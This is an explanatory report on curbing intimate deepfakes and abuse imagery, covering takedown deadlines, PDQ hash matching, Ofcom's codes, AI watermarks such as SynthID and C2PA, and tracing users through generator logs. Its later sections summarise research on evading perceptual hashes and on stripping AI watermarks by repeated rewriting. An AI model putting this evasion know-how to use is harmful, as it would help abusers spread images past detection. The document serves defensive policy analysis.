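Even victims with professional help may never get every image removed. In *Taking down my deepfakes isn't enough*, Paris Hilton (2026) writes that she and a company called Loti have found more than 105,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her, and that over 74,000, or about 70 percent, are gone. That leaves some 31,000. Hilton is Loti's chief advocacy officer, and she doesn't say how long the removals took or how many of the images returned. She is also far more famous than most victims, which probably means more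 deepfakes as well as more help. Still, if a celebrity working with a specialist company has removed only 70 percent, an ordinary person filling in web forms is unlikely to remove everything.

### How much of the audience is left

Removing a post can prevent only future views. If the rate at which people view a post halves every *h* hours, and the host removes it *t* hours after it went up, the removal prevents a fraction 2^(−t/h) of the views it would otherwise have received.

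| Time from posting to removal | Views prevented if *h* = 6 hours | Views prevented if *h* = 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 50% | 84% |
| 24 hours | 6% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 0.4% | 25% |
| 6 days | Almost none | 1.6% |

A platform that takes exactly 48 hours may therefore keep the image from a quarter of its potential audience or from hardly any of it, depending on how quickly interest fades. *t* is counted from posting, while the legal deadline is counted from a valid request. The victim who found the deepfake of herself on Thursday and got it removed on Sunday would be in the bottom row of the table.

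Facebook data suggest that interest in posts fades quickly. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) studied posts from American news sources around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. About 90 percent of engagement (reactions, comments and shares) came within 30 hours of posting. In the formula, that corresponds to a half-life of about nine hours, so only 2.5 percent of the audience would see a post after its first 48 hours.

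The researchers also estimated how much engagement Facebook's removals had prevented, by predicting how much the posts would have received if they had stayed up. Before the attack, removals prevented about 21 percent of the predicted engagement. Nearly a week after the attack, Facebook began removing older posts, and those removals prevented less than 1 percent. Facebook could report that it had taken down a lot of material, even though most of the people who would ever react to it had already done so.

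Schneider and Rizoiu (2023) are more hopeful about fast removal in *The Effectiveness of Moderating Harmful Online Content*. They modelled posts as chains of shares, in which each share can prompt others, and found that a European Union requirement to remove content within 24 hours could still reduce harm from the most harmful content, even on a platform as fast as Twitter.

A simple version of their model helps explain why. Suppose the direct response to any one share has a half-life of 6 hours, but each share leads to 0.75 further shares on average. New shares renew interest, so activity across the whole chain halves only every 6 / (1 − 0.75) = 24 hours. Removing the image everywhere after 48 hours would then prevent 25 percent of its total spread, compared with 0.4 percent if activity halved every 6 hours. An image that spreads widely may therefore be worth removing even when an ordinary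 post of the same age would not be. But this assumes that one removal stops the whole chain. If people have saved the file and posted it separately, each new post starts a separate chain that the removal doesn't stop.

News posts may not be a good guide to intimate deepfakes either. A picture on an obscure site might get few views in its first week and many more a year later, when someone links to it. The formula also counts every view as equally harmful, but a victim might care more about one colleague who searches for her name before a meeting than about a thousand strangers. Such searches don't drop off the way views on a social media feed do, so removing or deindexing an old page can still be worthwhile. On a fast platform, by contrast, 48 hours is too long to prevent most of the exposure.

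### Taking down the wrong images

Faster removal leaves less time to check whether a complaint is true. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the short deadline and the lack of a required verification procedure may lead platforms to investigate claims less thoroughly. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the Act's incentives create a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. A platform risks a large fine if it leaves up an image it should have removed, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith.

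The strength of this pressure depends on how likely a penalty is. As an invented example, suppose a post is worth $1 to a platform, and ignoring a genuine complaint carries a one in 1,000 chance of the full $53,088 penalty. Ignoring a genuine complaint would then cost about $53 on average, so the platform would do best to remove any post with more than about a 2 percent chance of breaking the rule. If the chance of a penalty were only one in 100,000, the expected cost would be 53 cents, and the platform would have no financial reason to remove even an obvious deepfake.

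The same law could therefore lead to too many removals on one platform and too few on another. Pfefferkorn expects something like this because she thinks companies close to the Trump administration, particularly X, may face few consequences, while others hurry to show that they are trying to comply.

People who post legal sexual material have the most to lose from careless removals. A rival or an abusive former partner could report a performer's consensual video and cut off part of her income. Pfefferkorn also worries about trans people and political speech. Trump told Congress in 2025 that he planned to use the Act himself, saying nobody was treated worse online than he was. The Act covers AI images only if a reasonable person would take them for real, so an obvious cartoon of a naked president should not qualify for removal, but a moderator with a long queue may remove it anyway.

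The objection that the Act will lead to wrongful removals rests so far on platforms' incentives, and no rate of wrongful removal under the Act seems to be public. X ignored every nudity report in the X experiment, but that was before the penalties existed, so the result doesn't show whether platforms will remove too little under the Act. X did remove all 25 images reported for copyright infringement, even though the people named as the copyright owners did not exist. Someone falsely claiming to own an image could have had it removed just as quickly.

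Supporters of fast removal can reply that a platform can restore a post but cannot recall copies of an image. That is a good reason to remove a nude picture of a private person before checking the complaint, because losing the picture for a day usually does little harm to the person who posted it. The argument is weaker for news and politics. By the half-life formula, if interest in a political post halves every six hours and a false complaint takes it down for 48 hours, the speaker loses nearly all of the remaining audience, even if the post is then restored.

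The Act also does little to get removed material restored. Under the DMCA, a user can answer a complaint with a counter-notice, and the platform may then put the material back. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no such procedure. *A Law of One's Own* (Qiwei and colleagues) suggests that platforms could hide a reported image from public view while they check the claim. This would protect a genuine victim within minutes instead of days, which matters if half the audience sees the image in the first six or nine hours. To be fair to everyone else, the platform would also have to hear from the person who posted the image, decide quickly, and act against people who repeatedly send false reports.

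Techdirt wants platforms to include removals under the Act in their transparency reports. The most useful figures would be how many requests they receive and refuse, how long each removal takes, how many posts they later restore, and how often the same image returns.

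## Hash matching: stopping copies of known images

Deleting an image does not stop someone from uploading it again, and nearly half of the images that Project Arachnid detected were ones it had already flagged to the same company. Hash matching can block the copy at upload, before anyone sees it and without another report from the victim, but only if the platform's list already includes the image's fingerprint.

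### From picture to fingerprint

The simplest file fingerprint, a cryptographic hash, changes completely when a single bit of the file changes, so re-saving a photograph defeats it. A perceptual hash instead describes what the picture looks like. Facebook built PDQ, one of the best documented perceptual hashes, to detect harmful content, and announced in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) that it was releasing it for anyone to use.

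According to the documentation of one version of PDQ on pkg.go.dev, the software shrinks the image to at most 512 × 512 pixels, converts it to greyscale and smooths it down to a 64 × 64 grid. A discrete cosine transform then describes the grid as a mixture of wave patterns of light and dark, from broad to fine. PDQ keeps 256 of the broadest patterns. For each one, it records a 1 if the pattern's value is above the median of the 256 and a 0 if it is not, which gives a 256-bit fingerprint.

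To compare two images, the software counts the positions at which their fingerprints differ, a number called the Hamming distance. PDQ's developers recommend declaring a match at a distance of 31 or less. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) gives the limit as 30. The two limits are equivalent for images of reasonable quality, because the median splits the 256 values in half, so each fingerprint has 128 ones and any two differ in an even number of places.

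Suppose a woman reports a deepfake of herself and a platform stores its 256-bit PDQ fingerprint. A man who saved the picture shrinks it, re-saves it and uploads it again. The broad pattern of light and dark has hardly changed, so perhaps 12 bits differ. This is below the limit for a match, so the platform blocks the copy. He then asks an image generator for a new deepfake of the same woman, in another pose and another room. PDQ does not recognise faces, so each bit of the new picture's fingerprint is as likely to differ from the stored one as to match it. About 128 bits differ, and the platform lets the picture through.

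Measurements on real photographs fit this example. In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) altered 250,000 pictures from the photo site Flickr and compared each with its original. They also compared about 50 million random pairs. Their averages for PDQ, converted into bits, were as follows.

| Comparison | Average number of bits that differ |
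|---|---|
| Heavily compressed copy | 2 |
| Copy enlarged by half | 6 |
| Small Windows thumbnail | 18 |
| Copy with a small watermark | 26 |
| Copy with 5% cropped from each edge | 83 |
| Unrelated picture | 128 |

The changes a picture undergoes as it passes between apps, such as compression and resizing, stay well within the limit. Dalins and colleagues, two of whom worked for the Australian Federal Police, got similar results on 225,887 images from child abuse investigations. PDQ matched 99.96 percent of the images after a change of file format. But when the researchers stamped a large opaque logo on each image, PDQ missed just over half.

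### Where to set the limit

A platform could catch more cropped copies by raising the limit. In McKeown and Buchanan's data, a limit of 84 would catch about half of them, but it would also produce more false matches. The distances between unrelated pictures clustered around 128 with a standard deviation of about 8. A limit of 31 is nearly 12 standard deviations below that average, so unrelated pictures should almost never match by coincidence. At 84, if the distances follow a bell curve, two unrelated pictures would match about four times in 100 million. Because each upload has to be compared with the whole list, something like one harmless upload in eight would match at least one fingerprint on a list of three million.

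At stricter limits, false matches are caused more by images looking alike than by chance. The closest of the 50 million random pairs differed by only 10 bits, perhaps because they were two shots of the same scene. Shorter fingerprints are more prone to false matches. *MONET* (2026), a paper about a large image dataset, shows groups of unrelated pictures whose fingerprints differed by one bit under an older 64-bit hash because their colours and layout were similar.

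If a generator makes a deepfake from a real photograph by changing only the clothing, the hashes of the two pictures may differ by far fewer than 128 bits. That could help a platform catch a second deepfake made from the same photo, but it could also lead the platform to block the innocent original, perhaps when the victim posts it herself. How often this happens would depend on how much of the frame the edit changes.

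The right limit also depends on what follows a match. If the match is wrong, holding a picture back for an hour while a moderator looks at it does little damage, whereas closing the account and reporting its owner to the police could do a lot. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) advises human checks on perceptual matches when the stakes are high. But these checks require somebody to look at the image again, which matching is partly meant to prevent. Dalins and colleagues conservatively estimate that repeat exposures to such material within Australian law enforcement number in the hundreds of thousands a year.

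### The Christchurch video

The best-known test of matching at scale came in March 2019, when a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killed 51 people and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook reported that the video had about 4,000 views before the company removed it, and that it removed about 1.5 million copies in the next 24 hours, more than 1.2 million of which it blocked at upload.

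Moderators could not have stopped 1.2 million uploads in a day by hand, nor could victims' relatives have reported them one by one. The other 300,000 copies, a fifth of the total, got onto the site. The true share was probably higher, because Facebook could count only the copies it found. People had cut the video, re-recorded it from screens and added things to it, and Facebook identified more than 800 visually distinct versions. Someone had to find and fingerprint each version that fell outside the matching limit before the system could stop it.

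Matching also did not stop the original broadcast, and by the time Facebook learned of it, someone had already posted a copy on a file-sharing site that Facebook did not control.

### Who keeps the lists

One platform's fingerprints protect only its own users, so charities collect fingerprints and share them with other platforms. For adults, the main list is StopNCII (short for "non-consensual intimate imagery"), which the British charity SWGfL runs. SWGfL's *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse* explains that the victim's phone or computer calculates the fingerprint and the picture never leaves the device. This matters to people who don't want to send a nude picture of themselves to strangers. StopNCII accepts AI-generated images as well as real ones.

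By November 2025, StopNCII.org covered 2 million images, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, and had supported over 785,000 cases, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). The social network Bluesky had recently joined. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs a similar service, Take It Down, for pictures of people under 18. The service is separate from the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

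The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, keeps a list of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of child sexual abuse material. The list held 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, about 95 percent of them of still images, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*. The IWF added 317,101 hashes during the year, and 54 member organisations subscribed to the list.

The IWF's staff look at every picture before adding its fingerprint to their list, but StopNCII's staff can't, because the picture stays with the victim. A match with the IWF's list is therefore much better evidence that an upload is illegal. StopNCII's list can be abused in the same way as takedown requests, since someone could submit the fingerprint of a lawful picture and a platform that trusted the list completely would remove it. This risk comes from protecting the victim's privacy, and it seems acceptable as long as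 someone checks the first match.

Both charities' totals count the images on their lists, not the uploads that platforms blocked, so they can't be compared with Facebook's figure for Christchurch. Two million fingerprints could have stopped tens of millions of copies or very few. In 2025, staff at SWGfL's helpline still had to report 20,841 images for removal, up from 15,518 in 2024. That could mean matching misses a lot, or that more victims asked for help.

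### What Ofcom now requires

Britain used to encourage platforms to use these lists and now expects them to. In its May *Statement* (2026) on detecting intimate image abuse, Ofcom decided to add hash matching to its codes of practice under the Online Safety Act, and the measure took effect on 30 September 2026. A company may use other means, but Ofcom (2026) warned that it must then prove they are equally effective at curbing the spread of these images.

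The measure applies to services at high risk of intimate image abuse if they are pornography sites, are file-storage or file-sharing services, or have more than 700,000 monthly users in Britain. Large services have to comply even at medium risk. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026) contains a parallel measure for the biggest search engines.

Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a service must check the images it already holds within a reasonable time. It must check new images before users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards, so a known image may still appear briefly. When the service learns of an intimate image that is missing from its hash list, it should take reasonable steps to add it. One victim's report would then help protect her on every platform that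 shares the list.

Ofcom's draft lets each company decide how close a match must be. The company has to weigh missed images against false matches, record how it struck the balance and review that balance at least every six months. The first time an upload matches a fingerprint from an unverified list, such as StopNCII's, the company has to review the upload. After that, it may remove further matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the system.

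These are sensible rules for copies, but the duty applies only where matching is technically feasible, so a reluctant company could argue that it isn't. The duty also covers only publicly shared content.

The first results concern companies more than images. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that by 26 October the regulator had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites. Several services were adopting StopNCII's system, and several others had blocked visitors from Britain instead. Such a block helps a British victim somewhat, since her neighbours and employer are less likely to see the picture. But people elsewhere can still see it, as can anyone in Britain who disguises their location.

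### Attempts to evade the match

Most people who repost an intimate image probably don't disguise it. For those who do, the evidence on whether hash matching still catches the image depends on how much they know about the hash. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) tested PDQ, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash against attackers who could submit images and see their fingerprints but could not inspect the software. The attackers had to change the fingerprint substantially while leaving the picture looking nearly the same.

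Madden and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that all three hashes are notably robust. The most successful attack worked on 1 percent of images against PDQ, 28 percent against NeuralHash and 92 percent against PhotoDNA. Randomly flipping a tenth of the bits in each fingerprint cut the figure for PhotoDNA to 27 percent. The test was lenient towards the hashes, because an attack counted as successful only if it changed at least 30 percent of the bits. For PDQ that is 77 bits, although changing 32 is enough to escape a match at the recommended limit.

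However, an ordinary uploader sees only whether the platform accepts the picture, not its fingerprint, and thousands of attempts from one account should attract attention. The researchers also tried the reverse attack, altering an innocent picture to match a chosen fingerprint, which could be used to frame someone, but they never succeeded.

Attackers with full knowledge of the software succeed far more often. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight hashes that use neural networks, and such attackers escaped a match 98.6 percent of the time on average. Full knowledge is realistic, since McKeown and Buchanan extracted NeuralHash from iPhone software for their own tests. Sun and colleagues' two-part defence cut the attackers' success rate to 11.8 percent. Before publishing the original image, its owner alters it imperceptibly to make its fingerprint more stable.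 When the platform receives an image, it compares it with the reference many times, adding a little random noise each time, and uses the majority result.

A newspaper that wants to protect its photographs could do both, but a deepfake victim cannot, because the abuser is the one who publishes the picture. With the noisy comparisons alone, which is the more relevant case here, the attackers still succeeded 43.8 percent of the time. Against attackers without inside knowledge, the comparisons alone only cut the success rate from 20.6 to 18 percent. The full defence can also make a hash worse at recognising copies with ordinary edits, such as crops and rotations. One of the eight hashes missed 0.5 percent of these copies before the defence and 23.6 percent afterwards.

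### The first upload

Even a hash that nobody could evade would stop only copies. If people make *N* posts containing *D* different images, and a platform fingerprints each image the moment it first appears, matching can block at most a share 1 − *D*/*N* of the posts. That limit is above 99.9 percent for the Christchurch video, which had about 800 versions in 1.5 million uploads. It is 98 percent for one deepfake posted 50 times and zero for 50 different deepfakes posted once each.

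Image generators weaken hash matching because they make a new picture as easy to produce as a copy. When Grok was posting around 190 sexualised images a minute, nearly all of them were presumably new, so a complete list of every known intimate image would have stopped hardly any. Matching becomes useful again when people save the pictures and pass them on.

Somebody also has to find each picture before anyone can fingerprint it. Ofcom says that a victim will need to report an image only once, through a service such as StopNCII. In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, a woman named Zoe says this doesn't help women who were drugged and raped and don't know whether they were filmed. Some of them now search the internet for pictures of themselves. People in deepfakes often don't know whether pictures exist either, since they were not present when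 somebody made them.

Extortion is an exception, because the offender usually shows the victim the picture as a threat. Children in Britain can send such pictures to the IWF through its Report Remove service, and the IWF fingerprints the illegal ones for its members. According to the IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove*, the service received 1,894 reports in 2025, two thirds more than the year before, and 21 percent of them involved faked imagery. Of the 1,175 reports the IWF acted on, about a third mentioned sexual extortion. If the child reports quickly enough, the IWF's members can block even the first public upload, though the offender still has the file and can send it to the child's friends by other means.

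The company that runs the generator could also help, because it has a copy of each picture at the moment of creation. If it later finds that a user got an intimate deepfake past its filters, it could immediately send the picture's fingerprint to the shared lists, before the victim knows the picture exists. This would save the days or weeks that pass before somebody finds the image, but it would not undo the first release.

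### Private messages and sites that don't check

A company's servers can match an upload against known images only if they can read it. End-to-end encryption prevents this because only the sender's and recipient's devices can read the message. In 2021 Apple proposed running its matcher, NeuralHash, on customers' own devices instead. Critics objected that a phone that checks pictures against a secret list of CSAM could just as easily check them against a list of political cartoons, and Apple eventually dropped the plan. A further, technical objection is that putting a matcher on every phone gives every attacker a copy to study.

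Both objections are serious, but excluding private conversations leaves a large gap. Many children who use Report Remove say their pictures are already circulating on messaging apps. Ofcom considers messaging services particularly high-risk and has made them a focus of its enforcement programme, but its hash-matching measure does not cover private conversations.

Some sites could check for known images but don't. American companies must report CSAM when they become aware of it, but the law does not make them search for it. Grimm (2024), in *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, found that 16 of the almost 250 organisations that report to NCMEC account for more than 97 percent of the reports every year, and Meta alone for over 84 percent since 2019. Apple filed 267 reports in 2023. The company behind the largest server on the social network Mastodon filed 16, although people are known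 to trade CSAM across that network. These counts reflect who is searching more than where the material is. The owner of a small site that makes its money from intimate images has no wish to search, and blocking a picture on Facebook does not remove it from that site.

### Recognising what nobody has seen before

For images not on any list, a platform can use a classifier. British rules on CSAM are moving in this direction. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) announced new codes in November that extend hash matching for CSAM to pornography sites. The IWF's head of policy, quoted there, welcomed the requirement that services also take steps against unknown material.

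Unlike a hash list, a classifier can catch a generated image on its first upload, before anyone has reported it. But it has to judge what the image shows rather than compare it with known images, and some of those judgements are hard even for experts. The IWF's analysts must be certain that a person is under 18 before they ask for an image to be removed. With older teenagers, they often rely on police records of identified victims because they can't be certain from the image alone. A classifier has only the image, so it is better suited to prioritising images for human review than to reporting people to the police.

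Consent is the difficulty with images of adults, as it is for filters on image generators. On a site that allows pornography, a nudity classifier would flag almost everything and could not pick out the pictures posted without the subject's consent. It works much better on a site that bans all nudity, because the platform can remove a picture without knowing who is in it or what they consented to.

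## Watermarks and tracing the source

A platform that receives a new deepfake has no fingerprint to compare it with, but the service that generated it may have left a signal in the file. That signal can help show whether AI made the picture, which service made it, and which user asked for it. Showing that AI made the picture does little for a victim, because a humiliating picture is still humiliating when viewers know it is fake. Identifying the user can lead to the person responsible.

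A watermark shows that AI made or altered a picture, and often narrows the source to the few companies that use that watermark. Signed provenance metadata can name the exact tool. To find the user, investigators need either a watermark unique to each user or the company's records. A missing watermark or missing metadata proves little, because some generators add neither and people can remove both.

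### Counting favoured words

The text watermark described in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) uses software that randomly divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list before the model chooses each word. The division depends on the preceding text and a secret key, so it keeps changing. The software then adds a small amount, δ, to the model's score for every green word, which multiplies the odds of a green choice by e^δ. If the model would otherwise choose a green word 50 percent of the time, a δ of 0.62 raises that to 65 percent.

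Anyone with the key can work out which words in a text were green, without running the model. If *g* of the *n* words are green, the detector computes

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

An unmarked text of n words should contain about n/2 green words, with a standard deviation of √(n/4). If a 200-word text has 130 green words, that is 30 more than expected. The standard deviation is about 7.07, so z is about 4.2. A detector that reports a watermark whenever z is above 4 should wrongly flag about three unmarked texts in 100,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that the true error rate is higher than this calculation suggests.

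Short texts are harder to detect. With the same 65 percent of green words, a 50-word text has a z of only 2.1. Predictable text is also harder to detect, because a model with only one sensible next word will choose it whatever its colour. Such a near-deterministic choice "gives the watermark nothing to shift" (*Watermark Claims Under Test*, 2026). Instructions for a chemical procedure may leave little choice of wording at many steps. If the share of green words fell to 55 percent, the detector would need 1,600 words to reach a z of 4, compared with about 180 at 65 percent.

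Rewording also weakens the signal. If someone replaces half of the 200 words, about 50 of the new ones will be green by chance. Adding the 65 green words in the untouched half gives 115, and z falls to 2.1. Text watermarks can therefore help trace copied passages, but not a method that a reader explains from memory.

### Marks inside and alongside a picture

The best-known image watermark is Google's SynthID. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes two programs, an encoder that adds an imperceptible pattern to the finished picture and a decoder that looks for it. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, it can work with any company's model. Indicator reported that OpenAI added SynthID to its generators in May 2026. The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026) also lists Nvidia and Kakao as partners. In October, Google opened a public website for checking files, which Kohli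 (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*.

Provenance metadata is stored in the file alongside the picture. The main specification comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A generator that follows it adds a cryptographically signed record of how it made or edited the file. Software can check the signature against a list of trusted certificates. Changing the record invalidates the signature, but deleting the record leaves an ordinary picture. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that the record describes a file's history and does not prove that the scene in it is real.

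### What survives an upload

Platforms often delete the metadata themselves. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues used ten popular AI tools on 21 September 2026 to make 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files carried detectable provenance signals. The researchers posted the files on four platforms and checked for AI labels a day later. Instagram had labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8, or 61 percent of all posts.

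They then downloaded the posts where they could. Most of the metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect their signals. This is good evidence that embedded watermarks survive ordinary processing better than metadata does, although 17 files is a small sample and nobody was trying to remove the marks. In July 2026, a fake picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed went viral. The fact-checking site Snopes found SynthID in it even though people had been sharing screenshots of it, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

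A surviving signal helps only if the platform reads it. OpenAI's files carried more kinds of signal than almost any others in the test, including C2PA metadata. TikTok and YouTube say they read that metadata, yet neither labelled any OpenAI file. An earlier test by Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, found that Instagram labelled only 14 percent of AI uploads. Instagram may have improved a great deal since then, but the tests used different files.

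Labelling was worse for posts that were already circulating. Rijsbosch and colleagues had experts examine 500 posts, most found by searching for subjects such as war and elections. Platforms had labelled only 33 percent of the deepfakes the experts identified, and those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted any realistic but false scene as a deepfake, so the 33 percent figure does not measure how well platforms recognise intimate deepfakes.

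### False alarms and forged marks

Even when a watermark works, the software that checks for it can report the wrong result. The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini chatbot several times whether a doctored White House photograph contained SynthID, and got contradictory answers. In July, Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID Detector Confuses Results Within Same Chat* (2026) showed that Gemini could repeat its result for the first file in a conversation when users asked about later ones. Google said it had fixed this. In October, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI. The people who posted the images denied that AI was used, and Google updated the tool.

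Their denials don't prove that the detector was wrong, since someone can use an AI editing feature without realising it. *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* reports that Google told Full Fact a watermark can't show whether AI created a whole picture or only modified an existing one. Someone could also exploit this limitation to discredit a genuine photograph without breaking the watermark's security. If a service that applies the watermark makes a trivial edit to real evidence of abuse, the result may carry a genuine AI mark, which an offender could then use to call the evidence fake.

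A platform should not remove a picture or accuse its owner because of a watermark alone. Appeals matter too, but *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media platforms, found only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let users appeal when the platform wrongly labels human-made work as AI.

### Watermarks in the sand

Even a perfect detector would fail if offenders could always remove the mark. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark "strong" if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly damaging the output, and "weak" if it has to survive only a specified set of changes. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

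The attacker must be able to judge whether an altered output is still as good as the original. They must also be able to make small random changes that often preserve its quality and that, over many steps, can lead to a wide range of other good outputs. In the proof, the attacker makes one such change after another and rejects any that lower the quality. A watermark with few false alarms can be present in only a small fraction of all possible good outputs, so after enough changes the attacker will almost certainly have reached an output without it. The attacker doesn't need the secret key and can use weaker models than the one that produced the text.

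Zhang and colleagues tested a rewriting attack on three text watermarks. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list scheme, and from 8.2 to 1.5 and 3.5 to 0.7 for the other two. The new averages are all below even the lenient threshold of 1.645, which would wrongly flag 5 percent of unmarked texts. GPT-4, which had no part in the attack, rated the successful rewrites only slightly worse than the originals.

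The main dispute is whether the assumptions hold in practice. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), a direct reply, argues that real texts keep traces of their origin through many edits and that automatic judges of quality make mistakes, so the attack succeeds less often than the theorem implies. Such results may weaken as models improve. Zhang and colleagues expect better models to help attackers, since a model that can write a good answer can usually recognise one.

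*CLUE-MARK* (2024) reaches a related limit for images by a shorter argument. Suppose nobody without the keys can tell pictures marked with one key from pictures marked with another. The two sets are then equally good by any test an outsider can run. A perfectly robust detector has to accept any change that preserves quality, so it would have to accept a picture with the wrong key in place of one with the right key. A reliable detector has to reject that picture, so no detector can be both perfectly robust and reliable.

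In both arguments, the attacker can replace the original with something quite different, as long as it is equally good. That works for a student who needs an essay, but not for someone who wants to pass on one exact picture. A harasser is more like the student, because another convincing fake of the same woman would serve the purpose. Weak watermarks are still useful against the many people who never try to remove them. But removal may not take much skill, since some websites already claim to strip SynthID, according to Indicator.

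### Europe's marking duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to put watermarks or similar machine-readable marks in its output. It also requires those who use generative AI to make deepfakes to disclose this visibly. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that these duties began on 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December. The Act exempts purely personal use from the disclosure duty, which probably excludes many of the people who make intimate deepfakes.

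A voluntary code of practice, announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), sets out practical steps for complying. In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance. According to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), the second draft encouraged metadata that names the AI system, its provider, the time and, for altered content, the type of edit. Investigators could learn from such a record which company to ask, but not which of its customers made the picture.

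The marking duty applies to generators, so it does not by itself stop a social network from stripping the metadata. The Digital Services Act lists prominent labels among the measures large platforms can take against serious risks, but does not strictly require them. Europe could make the marks much more useful by requiring platforms to keep them.

### From a picture to a person

A watermark can in principle identify the user as well. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes hiding a user identifier in each generated picture, which investigators could read under controlled conditions. Distinguishing a billion users would take at least 30 bits, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. The mark would need more bits to correct errors, since one damaged bit could otherwise point to an innocent person.

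Text is harder, as the green-list example shows. Suppose each of a million users had a separate key. If the detector tried every key with a threshold of 4, an innocent text would match about 30 users by chance. Keeping the overall error rate near three in 100,000 would require a threshold of about 6.5, and therefore about 470 words instead of 180. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) studies a related problem.

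Server logs are simpler than watermarks, because a company that stores each output with the account that requested it can search for a picture without needing a hidden mark. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that investigators in the United States generally need a warrant to see the contents of these logs. But logs hold the private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. Pfefferkorn is particularly worried about "reverse" warrants, which investigators use to make a company identify everyone who typed a certain prompt. Many innocent people might type the same prompt, whereas a search for the account that produced one particular picture should be much narrower.

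The first known American warrant of this kind to OpenAI was narrow in that way. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes how the administrator of several dark-web CSAM sites told an undercover agent about specific ChatGPT prompts and replies. Investigators had been looking for the administrator since 2019, according to heise online's *Precedent*. They asked OpenAI whose account matched the prompts and replies, and OpenAI gave them a spreadsheet of data. Investigators arrested a suspect, but Pfefferkorn does not say that the spreadsheet identified him.

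In another case, the log gave the FBI evidence against someone it already suspected. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* reports that the FBI used a warrant to get the prompts behind about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled someone the suspect knew.

The clearest example of a log leading to a suspect comes from Bucks County, Pennsylvania. xAI sent seven reports about 37 files that someone had uploaded or shared through Grok in April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1562*. Hoodline's *Grok Chatbot Trail Leads Cops to Bucks County Man* (2026) reports that detectives connected the account's email and internet address to a man's home and devices, and found the account active on his phone. Prosecutors charged him in June with offences including sexual abuse of children, though these are still allegations.

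There seems to be no comparable public case in which a watermark identified a user. Snopes used SynthID to show that the McConnell picture was fake, not to find its maker. For now, tracing a user in practice depends almost entirely on logs.

### How often a report leads anywhere

A log is useful only if it contains enough information about the user. More than 90 percent of the 135,000 reports that xAI sent to NCMEC in 2025 at first contained too little information for police to act on, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. xAI's Fernández (2026) told the committee's chairman that the company had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users by January 2026. Its reports now include internet addresses, along with names, email addresses and phone numbers where the company has them, and it keeps the data for 12 months.

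Amazon's AI division sent NCMEC 1.1 million reports in 2025, and police could not act on any of them. An Amazon representative told NCMEC that the company had deliberately designed its systems not to collect information about the content or the user. Collecting less data protects innocent customers but leaves investigators unable to identify a suspect. NCMEC has since said that the companies' reports have improved, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

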